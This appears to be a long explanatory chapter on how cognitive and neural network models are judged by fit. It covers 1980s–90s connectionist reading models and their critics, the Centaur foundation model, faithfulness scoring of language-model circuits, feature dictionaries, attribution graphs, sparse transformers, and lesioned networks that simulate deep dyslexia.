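Nearly all these comparisons used averages over groups of words. Daniel Spieler and David Balota tested how well the networks predicted naming times for individual words. For their 1997 article *Bringing Computational Models of Word Naming Down to the Item Level*, they collected times from 31 people for more than 2,800 words and compared them with the predictions of the 1989 and 1996 networks.

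The 1989 network explained about 10% of the variation between words, and the 1996 network about 3%. Three simple measures (a word's frequency, its length and the number of words that differ from it by one letter) together explained about 22%. So the repair that solved the problem of made-up words made predictions for individual real words worse.

A network can correlate at 0.915 with adult reading across conditions and still explain only 10% of the variance across words. Averaging over 24 words cancels out most of what is peculiar to each word and leaves the effect of the property the experimenter varied. The networks had captured little beyond the effects of those properties.

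Seidenberg and Plaut defended the models in 1998 in *Evaluating Word-Reading Models at the Item Level*. They argued that naming times also depend on how quickly people recognise letters and form sounds, which the networks leave out, and that some of the variation is noise. If one group's average times correlate at 0.8 with another's, only about 80% of the variation can be explained. Both points are fair, but they do not explain why three simple measures did so much better, since those measures were subject to the same noise and also left out speech. Balota and Spieler made a similar point in *The Utility of Item-Level Analyses in Model Evaluation*, arguing that the networks incorporate several variables that should have given them an advantage over such simple predictors.

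Predicting individual words has since become a standard test for models of reading. *The unbearable articulatory nature of naming* (Rey, Courrieu and colleagues, 2013) calls it a major challenge for these models.

### Fitting results that never happen

Even a much better fit would not have satisfied Dominic Massaro, a psychologist who studied how people combine the sound of speech with the sight of a speaker's lips. In 1988 he generated artificial results from theories that contradict each other, and showed that the same kind of network with hidden units could learn to reproduce them all, as well as patterns that no experiment had found.

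A small example makes the problem clearer. Suppose the sound supports the answer "da" with strength a, and the lips support it with strength v. In Massaro's own theory, the fuzzy logical model of perception, the two combine by multiplication:

probability of "da" = av / (av + (1 − a)(1 − v))

A rival theory might take the average, (a + v) / 2. If a is 0.9 and v is 0.5, the first theory predicts 0.9 and the second 0.7, so an experiment can decide between them. But a network with enough hidden units can learn either set of answers. It can also learn answers that no person gives, such as saying "da" less often when the sound and the lips both support it.

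Massaro restated the argument in 1991 in *Connectionist Models of Speech Perception* and contrasted such networks with one that had no hidden units. Six Mandarin speakers had identified each of 49 syllables, which combined seven vowel sounds with seven pitch patterns, as one of four words. The network without hidden units added up the evidence from vowel and pitch and could never give any answer a probability above 0.5, so it fitted the data very badly. Massaro took the poor fit as evidence against that network, but also as a reason to test networks of its kind, because it showed that they could be proved wrong.

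Massaro's argument is correct for a network trained on the human data it is supposed to explain. It applies much less to the reading model, which learned from correct pronunciations and had to match naming times without training on them. The test on made-up words also counts against the objection, because the 1989 network failed it. The objection applies to Massaro's own theory too. In 1992 James Cutting and colleagues found that it fitted random data better than a simple additive model did.

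### What a theory rules out

In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler generalised the complaint. They argued that a good fit is weak evidence for a theory unless the reader also knows how much the theory rules out, how precisely the experimenters measured the result, and whether other results were plausible beforehand.

Suppose an experiment finds that exception words take 30 milliseconds longer to read than regular ones. Theory A has adjustable settings that allow any effect from 0 to 50 milliseconds, while theory B allows only 25 to 35. Both fit the result. If every value from 0 to 50 was equally plausible in advance, B had a one in five chance of fitting by luck, but A was certain to fit. The result therefore supports B but is no evidence for or against A. If the measurement had a margin of error of 20 milliseconds, the true effect could be anywhere from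 10 to 50, and even B would get little support.

Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in 2002 that theory development should begin with a good fit but not end there. A theory that cannot fit the existing data is hardly worth testing further. This is sensible advice about the order of work, but a good fit is still weak evidence if nearly every candidate theory can achieve one.

By these criteria, the match across 14 conditions is less impressive than it looks. Seidenberg and McClelland themselves noted that several theories with very different assumptions predict slower naming of exception words, so the opposite result would have counted against all of them. Finer predictions are better tests. A strict rule theory doesn't predict that "gave" will be harder than other regular words, while a network that uses the same weights for "gave" and "have" should do at least slightly worse on "gave".

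Seidenberg (2007), in *Connectionist Models of Reading*, argued that later experiments had confirmed this drawback. Coltheart's group had by then implemented the dual-route theory as a computer program and shown that it simulated about twenty phenomena. Seidenberg replied that the program typically matched one experiment on a phenomenon but gave anomalous results for others. This is overfitting, where a model captures the accidents of one data set and fails on the next. The charge is serious, but it comes from the rival camp, and connectionists had their own embarrassing result in Spieler and Balota's 3%.

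### Does a fitting network explain anything?

Michael McCloskey doubted that a network would amount to a theory even if it passed every one of these tests. McCloskey's 1991 paper *Networks and Theories* used the reading model as an example. The published description gave general principles, such as distributed representation and gradual learning, and anyone could inspect the weights. But between these two levels, nobody could explain how the network pronounced a particular word or which of its properties were responsible for its success. McCloskey suggested treating networks like animal models in biology. A rat is a simpler system that a researcher can examine and interfere with to study memory. The rat is not itself a theory of human memory, and any theory has to come out of the research.

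The comparison is helpful, but the case for the network is weaker. Biologists expect a rat's brain to resemble a human brain because rats and humans share ancestors. A reading network has no such link to human readers, so the main reason to think it works as they do is that it behaves similarly. A good fit therefore still matters, because it is the reason to study this network rather than another.

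*Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (Goldsmith, 1998) recounts Seidenberg's 1993 reply to McCloskey, which distinguished descriptive theories, built around a particular set of data, from explanatory theories, which apply a few general principles that have independent support. The reading model was meant to be explanatory. Its principles came from work on other tasks, and it linked the effects of frequency and spelling in a way that nobody had built in.

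The link between frequency and spelling is a real explanation, and the "tint" experiment shows how it works. But the made-up words reveal a weakness in the appeal to principles. Seidenberg and McClelland credited the principles when the 1989 network matched people, but when it failed, they blamed the implementation and wrote that the failure cast no doubt on any basic assumption. They turned out to be right in this case, since a new code fixed the problem. But if principles get credit for every success and no blame for failures, the results don't really test them. Seidenberg acknowledged in 2007 that every model is false at some level of detail, and that part of the job is to find out whether it fails for an interesting reason.

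*Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (Green, 1998) made a more radical objection. In an ordinary theory, each part is there for a reason. Mendel's genes each accounted for a trait, and a theory of memory would make different predictions without a short-term store. Green asked what justified unit 123 in a network, and thought the answer was "No reason in particular". If a network with 326 units matches human behaviour, nobody concludes that the mind has 326 of anything, and a network with 325 might match it equally well. Green imagined a historian whose network correctly simulates political revolutions using 72 hidden units. The historian can't say what the units stand for, and so has learned very little about revolutions.

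The 1989 article partly answers Green's question. Seidenberg and McClelland switched off one hidden unit that "pint" activates but "mint" and "said" do not. The error score for the correct pronunciation of "pint" rose from 6.64 to 12.78, while the score for pronouncing it to rhyme with "mint" fell from 34.6 to 25.4. So the unit did have a function, though it also responded to many other words. The modellers discovered this function only after training, and it was not part of the theory they were testing.

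Goldsmith replied that Green had looked for the theory in the wrong place. Scientists put forward theories and use networks to develop and test them. The terms of a connectionist theory describe properties of whole networks, such as a tendency to settle into familiar patterns of activity. Goldsmith's best example was a study in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice varied the design of a damaged reading network and found that its errors depended on a property all the versions shared, and hardly at all on the details of the design.

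This is a good answer to Green, provided that modellers build different networks and compare them. If many different networks produce the same effect, the exact number of units is irrelevant, and what the networks have in common is a reasonable candidate for the explanation. Seidenberg and McClelland had done a little of this, getting similar results with 1,200 training words. The historian could also build other networks and find out what the successful ones share.

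A network that matched adult reading still would not show that people read in the same way. Coltheart argued that a task like reading has several workable solutions, and that the one backpropagation finds depends partly on the random starting weights. Psychologists want to know whether it has found the human one. Plaut and colleagues had checked whether their network contained two separate routes, a dictionary and a set of rules, by removing hidden units one at a time and recording which words it then read less accurately. Units that mattered for many exception words tended to matter for many made-up words as well, so the network had not divided the work that way. Coltheart objected that, with 100 hidden units and about 700 exception words in the training set, the network had no room to give each exception a unit of its own. The result could therefore have come from the modellers' choice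 of network size.

Bullinaria built a network that used neither the triples nor the repaired code. The best versions correctly pronounced every word in the 1989 training set and more than 95% of a standard set of made-up words, and Bullinaria also related their error scores to human naming times. Success with different designs strengthens the case for what the networks have in common, but it gives no reason to prefer the inner workings of any one of them.

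### Centaur

*A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) revived behavioural fit on a far greater scale. It describes Centaur, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1, trained further on 160 psychology experiments written out as text to predict what each participant did next. The experiments covered more than 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices.

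Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on participants they had left out of the training. It predicted their choices better than the specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments they compared. It also did well when they changed a task's cover story or structure. Comparing Centaur with many working models meets the old complaint that networks were tested without rivals.

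But Centaur is also much closer than the reading model to what worried Massaro. Its designers trained it directly on human choices, and a system of this size could learn many patterns that people do not show. Good predictions for new participants in a familiar experiment prove that it has not merely memorised individuals, but not that it reaches its answers as people do.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made this case in *Centaur: A Model without a Theory*. They tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could repeat 256, which a theory of human memory should rule out. In *National Science Open*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to choose a particular option every time. Centaur often still gave the answers that people had given to the original task.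 Part of its accuracy may therefore come from statistical cues in the text of the experiments rather than from anything like a participant's understanding of the task.

Sabrina Namazova and colleagues also found that Centaur's behaviour diverged from that of people when it was run through experiments by itself and had to continue from its own choices. Predicting a person's next choice is easier when the model is given all of that person's earlier choices.

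These results count heavily against the claim that Centaur captures human cognition in general, but less against using it as a tool. Binz and colleagues give an example of such use that McCloskey might have approved of. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. According to a simple theory, people choose the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this theory did not. In those cases, people had often followed the more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. The researchers revised the theory so that people weigh both considerations together, and it then predicted the choices about as well as Centaur.

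## Matching a model's outputs: how circuits and feature dictionaries are scored

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur by comparing its choices with people's. Interpretability researchers test a proposed circuit in a similar way, by comparing its outputs with those of the full model. They ablate everything outside the circuit, run what is left, and calculate a faithfulness score from how closely the two sets of outputs match. This score measures only what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, because the steps between input and output don't affect it.

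### Faithfulness

Researchers have defined the score in several ways. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use this formula:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − ablated model's score) / (full model's score − ablated model's score)

The "ablated model" is the network with every component ablated. The scores are usually logit differences, meaning the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. A logit is the raw number a model assigns to each possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities.

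Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 3.4 when the circuit runs alone, and 1 when every part is ablated. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 0.8. Without the subtraction, a circuit with no parts would score 0.25. A score can go above 1 if the ablation removes parts that lower the logit difference, or below 0 if the circuit gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one.

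The subtraction gives every score a baseline, which the PDP modellers often left out. For example, the past-tense network got 90% of the output features right on unseen verbs. Guessing gets about half of the features right, so the network's score would become 80%.

### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences about two people. One was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

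Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads, which carry out three main steps.

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. Subject-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that the next group pays to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

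The other heads fall into four groups. Two of them together detect the repetition in a second way. A third makes the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. The last group, the backup name movers, takes over the copying if the researchers switch off the ordinary name movers.

To test the circuit, they replaced the activity of every other head with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three different names. This kept the grammar and removed the information about which name was repeated. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. They didn't subtract a score for a fully ablated model. The result also did not depend on the 26 heads alone, because the researchers left all the MLPs (the blocks that process each token separately) running, and the model could not do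 the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

Wang and colleagues added two criteria because they thought faithfulness was not enough. If a model contains two separate circuits that can each do the task, either one alone would get a perfect faithfulness score, but an explanation that mentioned only one would leave out half of what the model does. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to keep matching when the same heads are removed from both. Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference in at least some situation.

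All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by as little as 1% of the original logit difference. The results for completeness were mixed. When the researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole groups, the circuit's score stayed close to the model's. But when they chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, almost as much as the model's entire score.

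They also compared the circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that make the right answer less likely. The simpler circuit was about as faithful, but it did worse when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. The targeted search, however, found large gaps in both circuits.

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a rival, looked for tests that could tell the two apart, and published the test that their own circuit failed. This is much better than the practice in 1986. But the rival was only a trimmed version of their own circuit. A circuit that used a different algorithm would have been a harder test.

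Wang and colleagues also made a new prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a mention of John instead lowered the figure to 0.4%, so the longer text was not the cause. They admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, and that they did not fully understand why it worked.

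### Different scores for the same circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that a circuit's score, such as 87%, depends heavily on how researchers run the test. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Researchers have to decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, what value to substitute for the original activity, and at which words to substitute it. They can also run the test in reverse, by restoring activity in a corrupted run, and they can intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model.

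When Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit, some versions of the test gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Replacing activity with activity from another sentence, instead of with an average, lowered it, and so did ablating at every word.

Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. Computing the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences first. Computing the percentages first gave substantially higher scores on the real data too.

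The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. For a few sentences, the score reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Spieler and Balota had found the same weakness in the reading networks.

Some of this variation is reasonable, because different ablations test different things. Setting activity to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include the parts that compute it. Mean ablation keeps that information, so the circuit only needs the parts that determine which name. Miller and colleagues illustrated this with tiny transformers whose true circuits are known because they are compiled from written programs. In an earlier study, three automatic methods for finding circuits had apparently made mistakes on these models. None of them made any mistakes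 once the true circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the methods used.

A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the test. Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit as a set of connections at particular words, but the version of the test that best fits this description gave a median score well over 100%.

Other circuits have scored even further from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in the small model Pythia and 0.07 for another in Google's Gemma. The score moved slowly towards 1 as the researchers included more features, which suggests that the circuits were too small to capture the whole mechanism.

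Researchers can now test a published circuit under many conditions without retraining anything. This makes robustness much easier to check than it was for the past-tense modellers in 1986, when every new run took a lot of computation. Researchers have often found that the circuits are not robust.

### A shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues dealt with the problem by fixing the same choices for every method in their benchmark, MIB. Its four tasks are the indirect-object task, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. MIB specifies the altered inputs for activation patching and keeps some test data private, including sentences with names and objects that are not in the public data. It also scores each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that nobody can report only the size with the best score. One of its two main scores is the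 average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1. Faithfulness values of 0.6 and 1.4 both count as a distance of 0.4, and a perfect method would score 0.

Random circuits serve as the control, and lower scores are better. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best method scored 0.02. On difficult science questions in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, random circuits scored 0.74 and the best method scored 0.18. So an arbitrary selection of parts would not produce a faithful circuit. However, one family of methods, which selects whole components instead of connections, scored 0.67 to 0.69 on the science questions, only slightly better than random circuits.

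Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a circuit they had specified in advance, so they could check whether a method found the right connections. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a true connection above a false one. Guessing should give about 0.5, and the best method reached 0.81. But patching every connection one at a time, which had produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may explain part of the failure. The method also measures each connection separately, so it can miss what several do together. A method whose circuits reproduce one model's behaviour well may still fail to find the true mechanism in another model.

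In a competition based on the benchmark later that year, the best circuit-finding entries combined several methods or discarded components whose effects were unstable, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Common rules make such results comparable, but a method that wins under one set of rules might not win under another. The rules also encourage researchers to keep working on the same few tasks.

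*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the indirect-object task, to study the model's failures, which occurred on about a fifth of the prompts. The task is now so well known that an AI agent that "discovers" its circuit may be recalling it from training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a description of the circuit that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote, with the name movers and the inhibition heads in their correct roles. GPT-5 credited the work to Anthropic, although most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

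### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

A circuit can score perfectly without being the only possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute "one or the other but not both", which Minsky and Papert had shown a network cannot do without hidden units.

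The researchers listed the possible circuits in this network and ran each one on its own. Eighty-five of them gave the right output every time. For each of these 85, the researchers then looked for interpretations that treated the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and were consistent with the units' activity. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

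Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might implement it. Many algorithms can compute the same function. To answer yes when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on, an algorithm could work out "A or B" and "A and B" separately, and answer yes if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could work out "A without B" and "B without A", and answer yes if either is true. Only the first algorithm has a step that detects both inputs being on. The researchers tested two algorithms by swapping internal values and checking that the output changed as it should under each algorithm, a test based on causal abstraction. Both passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

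As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, probably because it left less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling at about four functions. The researchers then trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

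This is Massaro's complaint turned round, because here several incompatible theories fit one network.

The problem is probably less severe for language models than for these small networks. The function has only four combinations of inputs, so it is easy to match, and testing on thousands of varied sentences should rule out many more candidates. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that does almost nothing. Méloux and colleagues accepted that their networks were toys, but argued that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. That is fair, especially since the simpler version of the indirect-object circuit was about as faithful as the full one in a real language model.

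Méloux and colleagues did not conclude that interpretability is hopeless. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may accept several explanations, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. Someone who wants to know what the network really does needs stricter tests. Choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't be enough, since it would be arbitrary to reject a completely different algorithm just because it uses one extra unit. The researchers suggested requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and testing it in several ways.

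PDP modellers faced this problem too, but they could not measure it, because nobody could list all the networks that would have matched children's use of verbs. Researchers can now at least count the rival explanations of a small network and examine any that fit equally well.

### Learned replacements for parts of a model

Feature dictionaries have a score much like faithfulness. To test a sparse autoencoder, researchers replace the model's activity at one point with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. They then measure the loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the actual next token.

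loss recovered = (loss after ablation − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss after ablation − original loss)

If the original loss is 3, ablation raises it to 8 and the reconstruction gives 3.25, the autoencoder has recovered 4.75 points of the 5-point increase, or 95%. If ablation had raised the loss only to 4, the same reconstruction would have recovered 75%. Deleting all the activity at one point in a model can severely damage its performance, so a high percentage may reflect the severity of the ablation more than the quality of the reconstruction.

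A dictionary can also give a good reconstruction without having found the right features. Mueller and colleagues tested features in Gemma 2 by overwriting a few of them with their values on another multiple-choice question. If those features represent the position of the correct answer, the model's answer should change in a predictable way. The answer changed as predicted 63% of the time with ordinary neurons, averaged over layers, and 54% of the time with features from a sparse autoencoder. A method that learned new directions specifically for this test reached 76%. Across the benchmark, the autoencoders' features were no better than neurons. Reconstruction scores alone would not have shown this, so the comparison with neurons is an important control.

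In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all of a model's MLPs at once with a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate what the MLPs compute. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained one transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and another with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

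When the transcoder replaced its MLPs, the research model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the easiest cases did not inflate the figure.

They therefore made a special version for each prompt they studied. At every layer, they added back the difference between the transcoder's output and the true output, and they held the attention patterns fixed. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. This match is no evidence for the features, because useless features would give the same match with larger corrections.

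It matters how much the features contribute to the output and how much the corrections do. Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph for each prompt, in which the nodes are active features, input tokens, possible outputs and the corrections, which they call error nodes. The strength of an arrow between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second, so a feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the next. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from those features to the answer.

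For one representative prompt, the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Completeness is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The stricter replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the prompt to the output. If 20% of the input is unexplained at each of two steps, only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, can be traced through both. The researchers then prune the graph to make it readable, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and another 20% of the explained behaviour.

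Reporting the unexplained part this way improves on 1980s practice. When a PDP model failed to match people, nobody could tell which step of human processing it had got wrong. An error node shows where in the model the explanation is incomplete. In one case, the model refused a disguised request for malicious software, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why it had refused.

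Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs against the original model by changing features and measuring the effects. The graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect. For the model as a whole, predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers. Results in individual cases were also mixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should likewise have given 92, as if it were adding 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

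These checks were easier to pass because the researchers usually changed a group of features together and typically reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. They acknowledged that their validation was very coarse and that the graphs make far more detailed predictions than the ones they had tested.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves a lot unexplained. Asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature that is active on the correct option. The graph doesn't explain how the model identified that option, because the model did so through attention. The indirect-object circuit, by contrast, explains attention heads and treats the MLPs as given. An attribution graph would leave out the circuit's most interesting step, in which some heads change where others attend. A companion paper applied circuit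 tracing to nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its explanations have the same limits as other attribution graphs.

### Circuits small enough to check

Much of this difficulty comes from the size of the circuits and the number of things each part does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to avoid it by training models whose units have few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models.

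The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else mean-ablated. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. This comparison is a useful control because it shows that the small circuits come from the sparse training and not just from a good search method.

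The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes one signal that is positive for any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there to the end of the text, where the copied signal determines the closing mark. Across the tasks, ablating everything except the circuit preserved the model's performance, and ablating only the circuit severely damaged it.

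Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. Among 40 tokens they average only 0.05, so we would expect the model to mistake the list for a simple one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake on long nested lists. They could also make it treat a simple list as nested by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

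These predictions are better evidence than a faithfulness score because they concern inputs outside the set used to find the circuit, they follow from a detail of the circuit's arithmetic, and a model that actually counted brackets would not make the predicted mistakes. The PDP group's early work on the past tense has little comparable evidence.

The researchers chose the three circuits they studied closely because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. They were confident about the quotation-mark circuit, reasonably confident about the bracket circuit, and less sure about the third, which tracks a variable's type. They also wrote that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such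 models can be explained individually, far more than in a dense control model.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They propose using them as "model organisms", simpler systems that may share mechanisms with the models people use. McCloskey suggested the same role for connectionist networks in 1991, and the same doubt applies, because a full explanation of the sparse model is only a hypothesis about the dense one. But Gao and colleagues can test that hypothesis directly, and the trick with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned a translation between their internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation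 mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark.

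## Damaging connectionist networks to imitate brain injury

Seidenberg and McClelland switched off a hidden unit in their reading network to find out what it did. Other connectionists damaged networks to see whether the networks would make the same mistakes as people with brain injuries. They called this damage a lesion, the medical word for injured tissue.

A match between a damaged network and a patient was impressive because the modellers had trained the network only on correct performance. If the network lost some connections and then read "river" as "ocean", as some patients do, the error had to come from the way it stored what it had learned. Massaro's complaint that a network can learn any set of results is therefore weak here.

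In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) added a practical reason for using networks. Earlier theories of reading were mostly diagrams of boxes and arrows, so simulating an injury required extra assumptions about how a partly damaged box would behave. A network modeller can remove a tenth or a half of the connections between two layers. Performance then declines gradually, so the modeller can compare the kinds of error as well as the abilities that survive.

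### Reading "river" as "ocean"

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". Some errors are both semantic and visual, such as reading "shirt" as "skirt". One patient read "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony". Most find concrete words like "table" easier to read than abstract ones like "justice", and they cannot pronounce made-up words.

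By 1987 researchers had described more than 30 such patients, nearly all with the same mixture of symptoms. A box-and-arrow theory could explain semantic errors by one injury and visual errors by another, but not why the two kinds of error almost always occur together. Perhaps the relevant brain areas happen to be close together, so most injuries damage both.

In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) proposed that a single injury anywhere in the system is enough. They taught a network the meanings of 40 short words from five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. Each of its 28 input units stands for a letter in a particular position, and each of its 68 output units stands for a feature of meaning, such as "has legs" or "found on farms". A typical word has about 15 of these features. Words in the same category share many features,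 but words with similar spellings need not have similar meanings. For example, "cat" looks like "cot" but is closer in meaning to "dog".

Activity passes from the letter units through 40 hidden units to the meaning units. Some meaning units also connect to each other, and they exchange signals with 60 "clean-up" units. These loops make the network recurrent, so the pattern of meaning changes from one step to the next. Hinton and Shallice ran the network for seven steps per word and used a version of backpropagation to train it to produce the right meaning over the last three.

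Training gives each word an attractor, a stable pattern that the network settles into from any pattern close enough to it. The attractors are like 40 hollows in a landscape, where a ball rolls into the nearest one. The letters of "cat" place the ball near the hollow for "cat", and the loop moves it into the hollow. Damage can shift the starting point or reshape the landscape, so the ball may roll into the hollow for a related word.

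The researchers damaged each part of the network in turn, by removing random units or connections or by adding noise to the weights. To determine which word the damaged network had produced, they compared its final pattern with the pattern for each word's meaning, using the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match. A word counted as the response if its cosine was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than any other word's. Otherwise, they recorded no response.

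They calculated how often errors would look meaningful by chance. Two words counted as visually similar if they shared at least one letter (36% of all pairs) and as semantically similar if they belonged to the same category (18%). Both were true of 6.2% of pairs. Out of 100 random errors, therefore, about 30 would be visual, 12 semantic, 6 mixed and 52 unrelated to the correct word.

Lesions almost everywhere in the network produced visual, semantic and mixed errors at rates above chance. The only exception was damage to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, which impaired performance least. Visual errors were more common after damage near the letter units, and semantic errors after damage near the meaning units. But Hinton and Shallice were surprised that damage confined to the clean-up loop, far from the letter units, also caused visual errors at rates above chance.

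Mixed errors needed a stricter baseline. Even if visual and semantic errors came from two separate processes, some visual errors would match the word's meaning by accident, and some semantic errors would match its spelling. The expected number is

mixed errors = V × s / (1 − s) + S × v / (1 − v)

where V and S are the numbers of purely visual and purely semantic errors, and v and s are the chance rates of 0.36 and 0.18. With 20 visual and 10 semantic errors, the formula gives 4.4 + 5.6, or 10 mixed errors. For all but one type of lesion, the network made more mixed errors than the formula predicts. Two patients whose errors researchers had analysed in this way showed the same excess.

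The damaged network also kept some information about words it failed to read. After losing every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read only 40% of the words correctly. When it gave no response, its activity pattern was closest to the correct category 91.7% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

After damage to the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, one network read 75% of the food words correctly but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. The same pattern in a patient might have suggested that the brain has a separate store for foods. The researchers then trained a second network from different random weights and gave it the same lesion, and it did not show the effect. If they had stopped at one network, as Rumelhart and McClelland did with the past tense, they could easily have built a theory on the food result.

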